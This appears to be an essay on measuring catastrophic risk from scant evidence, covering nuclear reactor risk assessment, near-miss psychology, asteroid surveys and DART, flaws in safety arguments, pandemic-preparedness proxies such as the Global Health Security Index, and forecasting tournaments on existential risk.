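Nuclear engineers have developed this method further than anyone else. An analyst starts with an event that disturbs normal operation, such as a loss of power from the grid, and draws a tree of what could follow. At each branch a safety system works or fails, and each path ends with the reactor's core either safe or damaged. For each safety system, the analyst draws a fault tree, which traces the system's failure to failures of single parts. The analyst adds the probabilities of rare faults if any one of them would disable the system, and multiplies the probabilities if the system fails only when several parts fail together.

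Suppose a nuclear plant loses grid power once in twenty years. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time, and a steam-driven pump that can cool the core without them but fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the annual risk of core damage by this route is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a million. Operators can estimate this risk without waiting for core damage to happen, because they can start the generators every month and count the failures.

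The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that the generators fail independently. If one diesel failure in twenty came from a cause that disables both generators, such as contaminated fuel, the chance of losing both would rise from 0.04% to about 0.14%, and the risk of core damage would be 3.4 in a million. Tests of one generator at a time could produce the same results whether or not the failures were independent.

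Early official estimates were based on much less evidence. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" exactly how low it was.

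The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call by its report number, WASH-1400, followed in October 1975. NRC staff later described it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, the systematic estimation of both the probability of accidents and their consequences. WASH-1400 put the probability of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. This doesn't contradict the 1957 figure, which was for an accident that also required the failure of the containment building, the structure meant to keep radioactive material in when a core melts.

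A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that WASH-1400 had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its estimates. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the American electricity industry funds, disagreed. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the estimates were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Reactors had already run long enough that a much higher accident rate would probably have been apparent.

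### The estimate and the accidents so far

The world's power reactors have since operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. At the rate in WASH-1400, about one core meltdown would be expected in 20,000 reactor-years. The three best-known accidents were at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down.

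| What the analyst counts | Observed | Observed rate per reactor-year | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 | 8% |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 | 0.4% |

The 0.4% in the last row, which makes WASH-1400's estimate look clearly too low, assumes that the five reactors failed independently. The three at Fukushima did not, because one tsunami disabled nearly all of the site's emergency diesels. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the record is only mildly surprising under WASH-1400's estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300.

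Other disputes concern which accidents to count. WASH-1400 analysed American light-water reactors, so its defenders can leave out Chernobyl, a very different Soviet design. Critics can add earlier accidents in which part of the fuel melted, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969. An operator who wants to know how often reactors like its own melt down has good reason to leave out unusual designs, but a government that wants to know how often nuclear power produces a meltdown anywhere should count them.

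On the main counts, the observed rate is three to five times the estimate. That is fairly good for a figure that analysts built mostly from component tests, before any large commercial reactor had had such an accident. WASH-1400 also got some details right. It said that a reactor was more likely to lose coolant through a small break than a large one, and at Three Mile Island the coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open.

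### Scoring real events

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after the Lewis group recommended that it study what was actually happening at plants. The programme's analysts calculate how close a real fault brought a reactor to core damage. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two scores. For an event such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given what had already gone wrong. For a part that was out of order while the reactor kept running, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

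If the grid fails in the made-up plant and one diesel doesn't start, only the other diesel and the pump still protect the core, so the conditional probability of core damage is 2% × 5%, or one in 1,000. If instead one diesel is out of order for 96 days but the grid holds, nothing visible happens, but the score still measures the loss of protection. The grid had about a 1.3% chance of failing in that time, so the fault raised the probability of core damage by about 13 in a million.

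*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the results for 2024. Plants submitted 165 event reports. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24, nine of which counted as precursors. A tenth came from an inspection. Most of the ten involved emergency diesel generators. One generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania was out of order for 96 days, and this counted as two precursors, one for each of the plant's reactors.

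The threshold for a fault of this kind is an increase of one in a million in the probability of core damage. For an event that interrupts operation, the threshold depends on the plant. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored six in a million but did not count as a precursor, because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, while a loss of grid power at South Texas scored four in a million and did count. Comparing the number of precursors at the two plants would therefore give a misleading picture of which had the more dangerous event.

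From 2015 to 2024 the programme recorded 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. But two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The count could have halved with little effect on the risk, as long as those two events still happened.

Hunter found no statistically significant increase in precursors or in any subgroup of them, and took this as a sign that plants and the regulator were managing the risk effectively. The figures can't support that conclusion, because with only two events of the most serious kind in ten years, even a doubling of their rate would be hard to detect. Hunter also notes 16 precursors from diesel failures in three years, which equals the programme's record.

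The programme uses models of the plant to score real events. If a model wrongly treats two safety systems as independent, every score that relies on both will be too low, and collecting more events won't reveal the error unless an event happens to disable both. The programme is therefore better at correcting estimates of how often parts fail than at correcting beliefs about what would happen after they fail.

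### When people take a near miss as proof of safety

In a near miss, something goes wrong but no disaster follows. Analysts with a model can weigh both facts, but people without one may notice only the good outcome.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, paid students according to how well they ran a simulated Mars rover. Each day the students decided whether to drive or wait. They read that a severe storm was very likely and would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Some also read that the rover had survived earlier drives through storms. About three quarters of those who read about these near misses chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people judge near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when the calculated risk is the same.

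Some of this shift could be reasonable. Suppose a student doubts the 40% figure and thinks the true chance of wrecking the wheels is equally likely to be 40% or 10%. Three harmless drives are 3.4 times as probable if the chance is 10%, so the student should lower their estimate from 25% to about 17%. It would be a mistake to lower it after learning that the 40% already takes past drives into account, or to lower it much further than a few drives justify.

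Later experiments used more familiar hazards. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people about a house and a Caribbean cruise in the path of a hurricane, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. They found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2015) reproduced in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened could become more careful.

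Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who learned of an earlier hurricane near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who learned nothing about the past or who learned of a near miss with some obvious harm. The first group's appetite for risk hadn't changed, but they had become more optimistic.

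An experiment with real money is evidence against the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman's claim that the research is "unequivocal" in showing that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them. In *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019), 160 people watched a wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost anyone without insurance 18 units of experimental money. A near miss was a spin that stopped on a field next to the losing one. If near misses reassure people, participants should pay less for insurance after one.

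In the experiment by Heinrich and colleagues, near misses had no significant effect on what people would pay or accept for insurance when a random draw set the price. When people traded with one another, a near miss led buyers to raise their offers by 0.26 units, about a tenth of the average offer. Heinrich and colleagues acknowledged that this appears to contradict the earlier findings, but their experiment was not a direct replication. Everyone could see that the chance of a loss was 1 in 18, so a near miss carried no information and people had little room to interpret it as a sign of resilience. Each person also saw only about two near misses, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

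Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, reported four studies in which people who thought more concretely gave more weight to the details of a near miss and neglected the underlying probability. Construal level theory holds that distance in time or space makes people think more abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* tested that theory with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions and found very little of the expected effect. For distance in time, the standardised effect was 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original study. This weakens Kirshner's explanation but doesn't show that near misses fail to reassure people.

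Organisations can apparently counter this tendency. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, rather than treat them as successes, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Such records can't establish whether the leaders' emphasis caused the change. The number of near misses on file also depends partly on who is willing to report them, so a fall in the number could mean fewer dangerous events or less honesty about them. The same applies to any register of AI incidents.

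### Smaller disasters

A theory about a great disaster often makes predictions about smaller ones, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends using those predictions to test the theory. If a risk estimate also implies how often smaller disasters should happen, people can check whether the observed number fits.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people happens every two years, and that each tenfold increase in deaths makes epidemics one third as frequent. A billion deaths is six tenfold increases from a thousand, so an epidemic that kills at least a billion people should happen about once in 1,460 years. If each increase instead made epidemics one quarter as frequent, the interval would be about 8,200 years. Nobody has ever recorded an epidemic that killed a billion people, but records of epidemics that killed thousands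 or tens of thousands can help to decide between the two ratios.

The extrapolation depends on the assumption that large epidemics arise in the same way as small ones. An engineered pathogen that spreads before symptoms appear might have no counterpart among the smaller epidemics, in which case even a century of excellent records would provide no information about the greatest danger. A small effect can also seem large after extrapolation, because a modest error in the ratio enters the calculation six times.

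### Asteroids

Asteroids are an unusually favourable case because telescopes can find them before they hit. Surveys have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and astronomers know of none that will hit Earth within the next century. They have found fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres, which could destroy a large region.

Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed by checking how many of the asteroids in a new survey were already known. If the survey detects 200 large asteroids and 190 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue probably holds about 95% of all large asteroids. Engineers who draw fault trees seldom have even a partial check like this on how many routes to failure they have left out. The method works less well for asteroids that are hard to see with any telescope, such as those that approach from the direction of the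 Sun.

Suppose that about 1,000 asteroids are wider than a kilometre and that one of them hits Earth about every 500,000 years. Before any survey, the estimated risk is two in a million a year, or about 1 in 5,000 over the next century. After a survey finds 950 of them and shows that none is on course to hit, the estimate falls to one in ten million a year. The survey has shown that the risk is small, but it has not reduced the risk, because every asteroid is still on the same path.

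The survey could also have found an asteroid on course to hit Earth. Suppose the estimated chance of a large impact in the next century is 1 in 5,000, and a perfect survey then finds every large asteroid and calculates its path for that period. The estimate would fall to zero in about 4,999 cases out of 5,000 and rise to near certainty in the remaining one, so the average would still be 1 in 5,000. The survey can save lives only if it finds an asteroid that will hit Earth and people can then do something about it. It is therefore a mistake to credit the survey with the whole fall in the estimate, because finding that no asteroid is on course to hit Earth doesn't prevent an impact.

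An asteroid scare in early 2025 illustrates this. The estimated probability that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3% in February, then fell close to zero within days as astronomers made further observations. The asteroid's path hadn't changed, but the early observations fitted a wide range of possible paths, including some that hit Earth. As the range narrowed, those paths made up a larger share of it, so the probability rose, then fell when the range no longer included Earth.

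NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) addressed the other half of the problem, whether people could move an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 a spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos, and the impact shortened this by about 33 minutes. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as the minimum for success.

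The test was valuable mainly because theory could not settle how much extra push an asteroid gets from the debris that an impact throws backwards. The total push was probably between two and five times what the spacecraft alone would have given. The range is so wide because scientists didn't know the mass of Dimorphos. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft, which left Earth in October 2024, is due there in late 2026 to measure it.

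NASA's DART mission, which crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos to change its orbit, tested one part of asteroid defence in conditions where failure would have cost only money. NASA learned the result within weeks and can use it to design another mission, which is ordinary outcome feedback. But the result doesn't apply to every asteroid. A kilometre-wide asteroid of the same density has about 244 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same push would change its speed by 1/244 as much. A solid asteroid may throw off less debris than a loose pile of rubble. DART also didn't test whether governments could agree on a mission and launch it in time.

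DART reduced the risk of an asteroid impact if it made a future deflection more likely to succeed, even if no deflection is ever needed. Prevention can make progress in this way without the catastrophe ever occurring. The size of the reduction depends on how likely it is that an asteroid will need deflecting and on everything else that would have to go right.

### When the argument itself is wrong

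Weinberg warned that an analyst can also leave out an entire route to the catastrophe. Hunter reports that the American reactor programme found no new ways for components to fail, which is some evidence that its lists of failures are good. If all 74 precursors in a decade followed listed routes, then unlisted routes probably account for at most about 4% of precursors, by the rule of three. But two of those 74, or less than 3%, carried most of the risk, so a route too rare to appear in the record could still account for most of it.

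Ord and colleagues generalise this worry to everything that might be wrong with a risk assessment. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion has really calculated its probability if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a probability of one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million. That is almost all of the total risk, which is about 1,000 times the expert's figure.

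"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk assessment into errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. Physicists understood the theory behind the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His error was one of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet's interior.

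One chance in 1,000 of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals give, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also examine a safety argument that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York had a risk below two in a billion per year of creating a dangerous form of matter. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of a flaw in the argument would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk it was meant to bound.

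Their main evidence that this happens in practice is less secure. They say the collider ran for five years on a safety report that was flawed because the physicists had overlooked the observation selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out. If Thomas is right about such effects, that part of the original report was sound and Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was mistaken. Either way, at least one group of careful experts must have got the argument wrong, so the case still supports the general point.

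Doubt about the argument behind a moderate risk estimate can lower the estimate as easily as raise it. But when the estimate is one in a billion, nearly any other value is higher, so doubt should usually raise it. For the same reason, doubt about an estimate close to 100% should usually lower it.

The most questionable number is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues chose one in 1,000 for illustration and admit that it is harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. If they had chosen one in a million, the total would have been two in a billion, close to the expert's own figure. An experiment isn't likely to destroy the planet just because a proof of its safety fails. They accept this about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove with complete certainty that dropping it is harmless, but they see no plausible way it could cause a disaster, and refusing to drop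 it might be just as dangerous. The dispute in any real case is therefore about how plausible the mechanism was before the safety argument began, which the formula can't determine.

Some improvements reduce the total risk much less than the calculated risk. With the same illustrative figures, suppose that engineers add safety systems that lower the calculated risk of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in a billion, a thousandfold reduction. The chance of one in a million that comes from flaws in their analysis remains, so the total risk falls only from about two in a million to about one in a million. Even if the new parts passed every test, the engineers couldn't learn from those tests that they had only roughly halved the risk.

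To reduce the rest, they need a separate argument that doesn't share the flaws of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for working this way. Its first argument was that any black holes the machine created would quickly evaporate. The second was that stable ones would keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. The third was that even stable, neutral black holes would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The second and third arguments each cover cases in which the one before fails. But the arguments rely on some of the same physics, so the chance that all three are wrong is higher than multiplication would suggest,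 as it was for the two diesel generators.

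## Intermediate measures and whether they track the risk

Many prevention programmes have no precursor to count. A laboratory that learns to recognise new viruses sooner, for example, doesn't make outbreaks rarer. Its staff usually judge their work by a proxy, a measurable quantity they use in place of the risk. Unlike a precursor, a proxy doesn't have to be a step on the way to the catastrophe.

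A programme affects the risk through a chain of steps. Staff carry out an activity, such as collecting samples, which produces an output, such as genetic data. The output improves a proxy, such as the time it takes to detect a new virus, and people hope that a better proxy means a lower risk. Staff can often get quick and accurate feedback on the early steps, but that feedback can't show whether a later step fails, and one failed step is enough to make the whole programme useless.

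### Early detection of pandemics

Kaufman complained in 2015 that mathematical work on AI had almost no feedback. He later joined the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which tries to identify future pandemics earlier by looking for pathogens in genetic sequencing data. He argues that projects to prevent extinction have intermediate steps, and he expects technical work to succeed most where those steps are testable and closely connected to the risk.

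He has listed several questions that his own field can test. Researchers can measure how much of a virus appears in sequencing data when a given fraction of people have it, how well they can identify known pathogens, and which ways of preparing a sample leave the most human virus in it. They can also test part of their ability to find new pathogens by withholding everything they know about a familiar virus from their software and checking whether it still flags the virus.

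Suppose, as a made-up example, that when 1% of a city's residents have a virus, one in every ten million genetic fragments in the sewage comes from it, and that this share rises and falls in proportion to infections. A team that reads a billion fragments a week would then find about 100 from the virus. If the team needs 10 to be confident, it can detect the virus once 0.1% of residents have it. Reading two billion fragments a week would lower this to 0.05%, which gives one more week of warning if infections double every week. Reading ten billion would give about 3.3 more weeks, because a tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings.

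The team can check those numbers against viruses that are already circulating. But the benefit also depends on what people do with the warning:

reduction in risk = weeks of warning gained × reduction in risk per week of warning.

If health officials never act on a new virus until hospitals start to fill, the second term is zero, and so is the benefit, however many weeks the team gains. The team would measure the same improvement whether officials ignored its warnings or acted on them at once, so the improvement is not evidence about how officials respond (its likelihood ratio is 1).

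A better score on the proxy can even make a later step worse. The team could gain the same week of warning without paying for more sequencing if it raised the alarm after 5 viral fragments rather than 10. But this would also cause more false alarms, and officials who had seen several of them might respond more slowly to a real one.

A critic can therefore accept that Kaufman gets feedback but object that it is still several steps from the risk. To estimate how much better sequencing reduces the risk, someone has to judge how likely a catastrophic pandemic is this century, whether it would come from a known pathogen, how likely the improvement is to catch a threat that would otherwise go unnoticed, and how much early notice would help. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance of such a pandemic, that the improvement gives useful extra warning in 20% of cases, and that the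 warning prevents the catastrophe in 5% of those. The improvement then lowers the risk by one in 10,000. If each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true reduction could be between about one in 370 and one in 270,000. Measurements of sequencing help estimate part of the 20% figure, but not the other two.

The critic's point is weaker when people compare similar projects. Suppose two methods cost the same and detect the same viruses, but one gives two weeks of warning and the other gives one. The first is better as long as extra warning has any value, because the steps after the alarm are the same for both. The team can choose between them without knowing the risk of a pandemic. But a method that finds only known viruses and one that also finds new ones differ in the later steps too, and comparing sequencing with bed nets requires an estimate for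 every step.

People can test some of the later steps as well. A health ministry could send its officials an unannounced report of a fictional virus and time their response. This would expose officials who do nothing, though it wouldn't show how they would behave with an economy at stake.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

COVID-19 gave researchers a rare chance to compare a proxy for preparedness with an actual pandemic. In November 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit released the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was about 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

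Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared these scores with the record of 36 wealthy countries up to 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries by cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, and averaged the four ranks. Countries that did better on the index tended to do worse in the pandemic, with a rank correlation of −0.41. Some of the starkest cases were these:

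| Country | Rank on the index, out of 195 | Rank by deaths per million, out of 36 (1 is fewest) | Overall rank in the pandemic, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 29 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 33 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 31 | 36 |
| Australia | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 2 | 1 |

The overall ranking is a crude measure. Countries recorded recoveries so differently that the recovery rate was under 0.5% in the United Kingdom and over 124% in New Zealand. Iceland and Luxembourg had the most recorded cases per million, but they had also done the most tests, which probably made their case numbers look worse. The virus had also reached some countries earlier than others.

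Deaths are a better measure, but they still make well-prepared countries look worse than they were. Countries with weak health systems failed to record many deaths from COVID-19. Rich countries tend to score well on the index, but they also have a larger share of old people, who were much more likely to die of the disease.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, tried to correct for differences in diagnosis and age structure among 183 countries. They used excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, so that a country's ability to diagnose COVID-19 would matter less. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate.

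Suppose the American death rate is 1,000 per 100,000 people over 65 and 50 per 100,000 younger people. At those rates, a country where 20% of people are over 65 would have 240 deaths per 100,000 people, and one where 4% are over 65 would have 88. If both actually have 150, their ratios of actual to expected deaths are 0.63 and 1.70. The older country did much better given the age of its population, although the crude death rates are identical.

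Before adjusting for age, Ledesma and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.11 between the index and excess deaths, with better-prepared countries having slightly more deaths. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths than their age structure would suggest. This correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. After a further adjustment for income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a worldwide average ratio of 1.79. The 2019 and 2021 editions of the index gave nearly the same results, so the findings don't depend on scores that the index's makers revised during the pandemic.

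However, the result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths one uses. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and the association disappeared when they switched to those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Much of Africa and Asia lacks good death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. For countries that score below 40 on the index, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sets rely too heavily on officially reported deaths, which poor countries undercount. That is plausible, but if the institute's model predicts deaths partly from features that the index also measures, some of the correlation comes from the model.

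They also tested 57 measures, so they set a stricter threshold of p < 0.0009 to allow for chance findings. After the adjustment for income, the overall score missed that threshold (p = 0.0015), as did the categories for prevention, detection and response. Only one of the six categories, "risk environment", met it, and this was also the only category that stayed associated with fewer deaths on all three sets of estimates. It covers things like effective government and social inequality. Real-time surveillance, the measure closest to Kaufman's work, showed no clear association with deaths.

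Three of the eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index. They still published the results that went against it, and their adjustment for age was clearly needed. But their conclusion that the analysis "confirms" the value of preparedness is too strong. Poor data probably produced the early finding that higher scores went with worse outcomes. The later evidence establishes that higher scores go with better outcomes only for the index's measures of the quality of government and society.

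Another defense of the GHS Index, made in Think Global Health, is that such measures are tools for finding gaps and were never meant to predict health outcomes. But governments fill gaps because they expect better outcomes. If countries with fewer gaps don't fare better, governments need some other reason to think that these are the gaps worth filling. *The BMJ*'s *Explaining covid-19 performance* credits the index with showing that the world in general was badly prepared, but lists ten factors that seem to have kept it from predicting how individual countries would do, including politics and the role of civil society. Some countries also built up their capacity "on the fly" during the pandemic, according to the index's makers, so an accurate score from 2019 could still predict little.

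Even a strong correlation would not have shown that raising a country's score saves lives. A government can raise its score by writing an emergency plan in a month, without getting any better at responding to a pandemic. COVID-19 also didn't threaten civilisation, so a measure that tracked outcomes for it might not track them for a pandemic that did. Researchers disagreed about whether the score tracked the outcome even with data on 183 countries and millions of deaths, which is much more than people who work on unprecedented catastrophes will have.

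### Signposts

Bostrom has suggested looking for signposts that show whether existential risk as a whole is rising or falling, such as the degree of international cooperation. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a forum essay criticising the view that people should do whatever is best for the very long-term future, reports this suggestion and makes two objections to it.

First, it is hard to tell whether an intervention changed the signpost, even long afterwards. The essay's example is the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of policy. The Second World War began eleven years later, but nobody can observe how the 1930s would have gone without the pact. Second, nobody can confirm that existential risk falls when cooperation increases, or measure by how much.

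The second objection is more serious because better data on cooperation wouldn't answer it. People can observe whether countries that cooperate more fight fewer ordinary wars, and that is some reason to expect fewer catastrophic ones. But cooperation could also raise other risks, for instance by spreading dangerous biological techniques to more laboratories. Anyone who uses cooperation as a signpost has to judge that it lowers the risk of catastrophic war more than it raises these other risks.

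Signposts still have some use. Without one, people would still have to judge whether the world was becoming safer, and would probably do so less carefully. A signpost at least separates measurements from assumptions, so that others can dispute the assumptions.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests using several early-warning signs at once. Each should be closely related to the long-run outcome but not to the other signs, so that together they provide more information than any one alone. But nobody can calculate how closely a sign is related to an outcome that has never happened. In the simplest version of the method, informed people estimate that relationship intuitively.

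### Forecasts of existential risk

Another possible proxy is the judgement of good forecasters. If their forecasts were reliable, a donor could judge a programme by whether they expected it to lower the risk, instead of by the outcome. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most ambitious attempt so far to find out what such forecasters think.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years away, and 89 were experts, mostly in fields related to the risks. The tournament had four stages and rewarded accurate predictions and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

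The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of discussion.

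Other details make it hard to treat either figure as a measurement. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who remained may have been unusually worried about these risks. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought that the tournament's participants were less affected by the format, but nobody had tested how much less.

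By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether the more accurate forecasters had given higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but as individuals neither group beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast.

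The lack of a correlation is weak evidence on its own. There were only 38 questions, and several concerned the same technologies, so luck probably accounts for a good part of any forecaster's score. That would hide a modest link between accuracy and views about risk.

The pattern of errors is more informative. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so than experts. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The experts' probability was about 3.7 times as high, which is a reason to trust experts more on the speed of AI progress. The Olympiad result has little bearing on whether fast progress leads to extinction.

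The later questions may not help much either. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two groups make similar forecasts, the likelihood ratio between their views stays close to 1 whatever happens. One exception is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. Again, the result will be evidence about when the technology arrives more than about how dangerous it is.

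### Scoring questions that never resolve

Forecasting tournaments normally work because the organisers can reward accurate forecasts. They can't reward a correct forecast of extinction, because no one would be left to receive the reward. They also can't check a forecast of how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a substitute in which the organisers divide people with strong forecasting records into separate teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and pay them according to how close they come.

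Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. A careless guesser would say zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. All three could win by agreeing on any of these numbers, including zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can match her only by doing it too.

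The method can fail if friends on different teams collude, or if someone hides their true belief because they expect the other team to be biased. It can also fail if a forecaster leaves out a fact that they think nobody else has found, so Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5% (0.9^50).

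To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They promised prizes to one group for accuracy and to another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a control group that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, median scores were −0.53 for the group paid for accuracy, −0.52 for the group paid to match the panel and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better than the group paid to match the panel.

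The experiment shows that people who try to match good forecasters forecast well when those forecasters are right. Superforecasters are usually right on questions about the next month, but nobody has been able to check whether they are right about the next century.

The example with Anna also assumes that everyone who does the serious work arrives at the same answer. The persuasion tournament suggests that this assumption is wrong for existential risk, since experts and superforecasters worked on the same questions for months, and the experts ended up at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%. Someone trying to win a prize under reciprocal scoring should therefore answer close to 6% if the other team is made up of experts and close to 1% if it is made up of superforecasters, so the winning answer would depend mainly on whom the organisers had invited.

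Reciprocal scoring can also penalize a forecaster for being right. Suppose the true risk is 10%, but all but one of the forecasters share a mistaken assumption and answer 1%. The one who spots the mistake and answers 10% gets the worst score. The method can usefully reduce carelessness and random error, but it cannot correct an error that the whole panel shares. In their 2022 paper, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend treating such scores "warily, as imperfect proxies", and trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias or help to predict things that people can observe.

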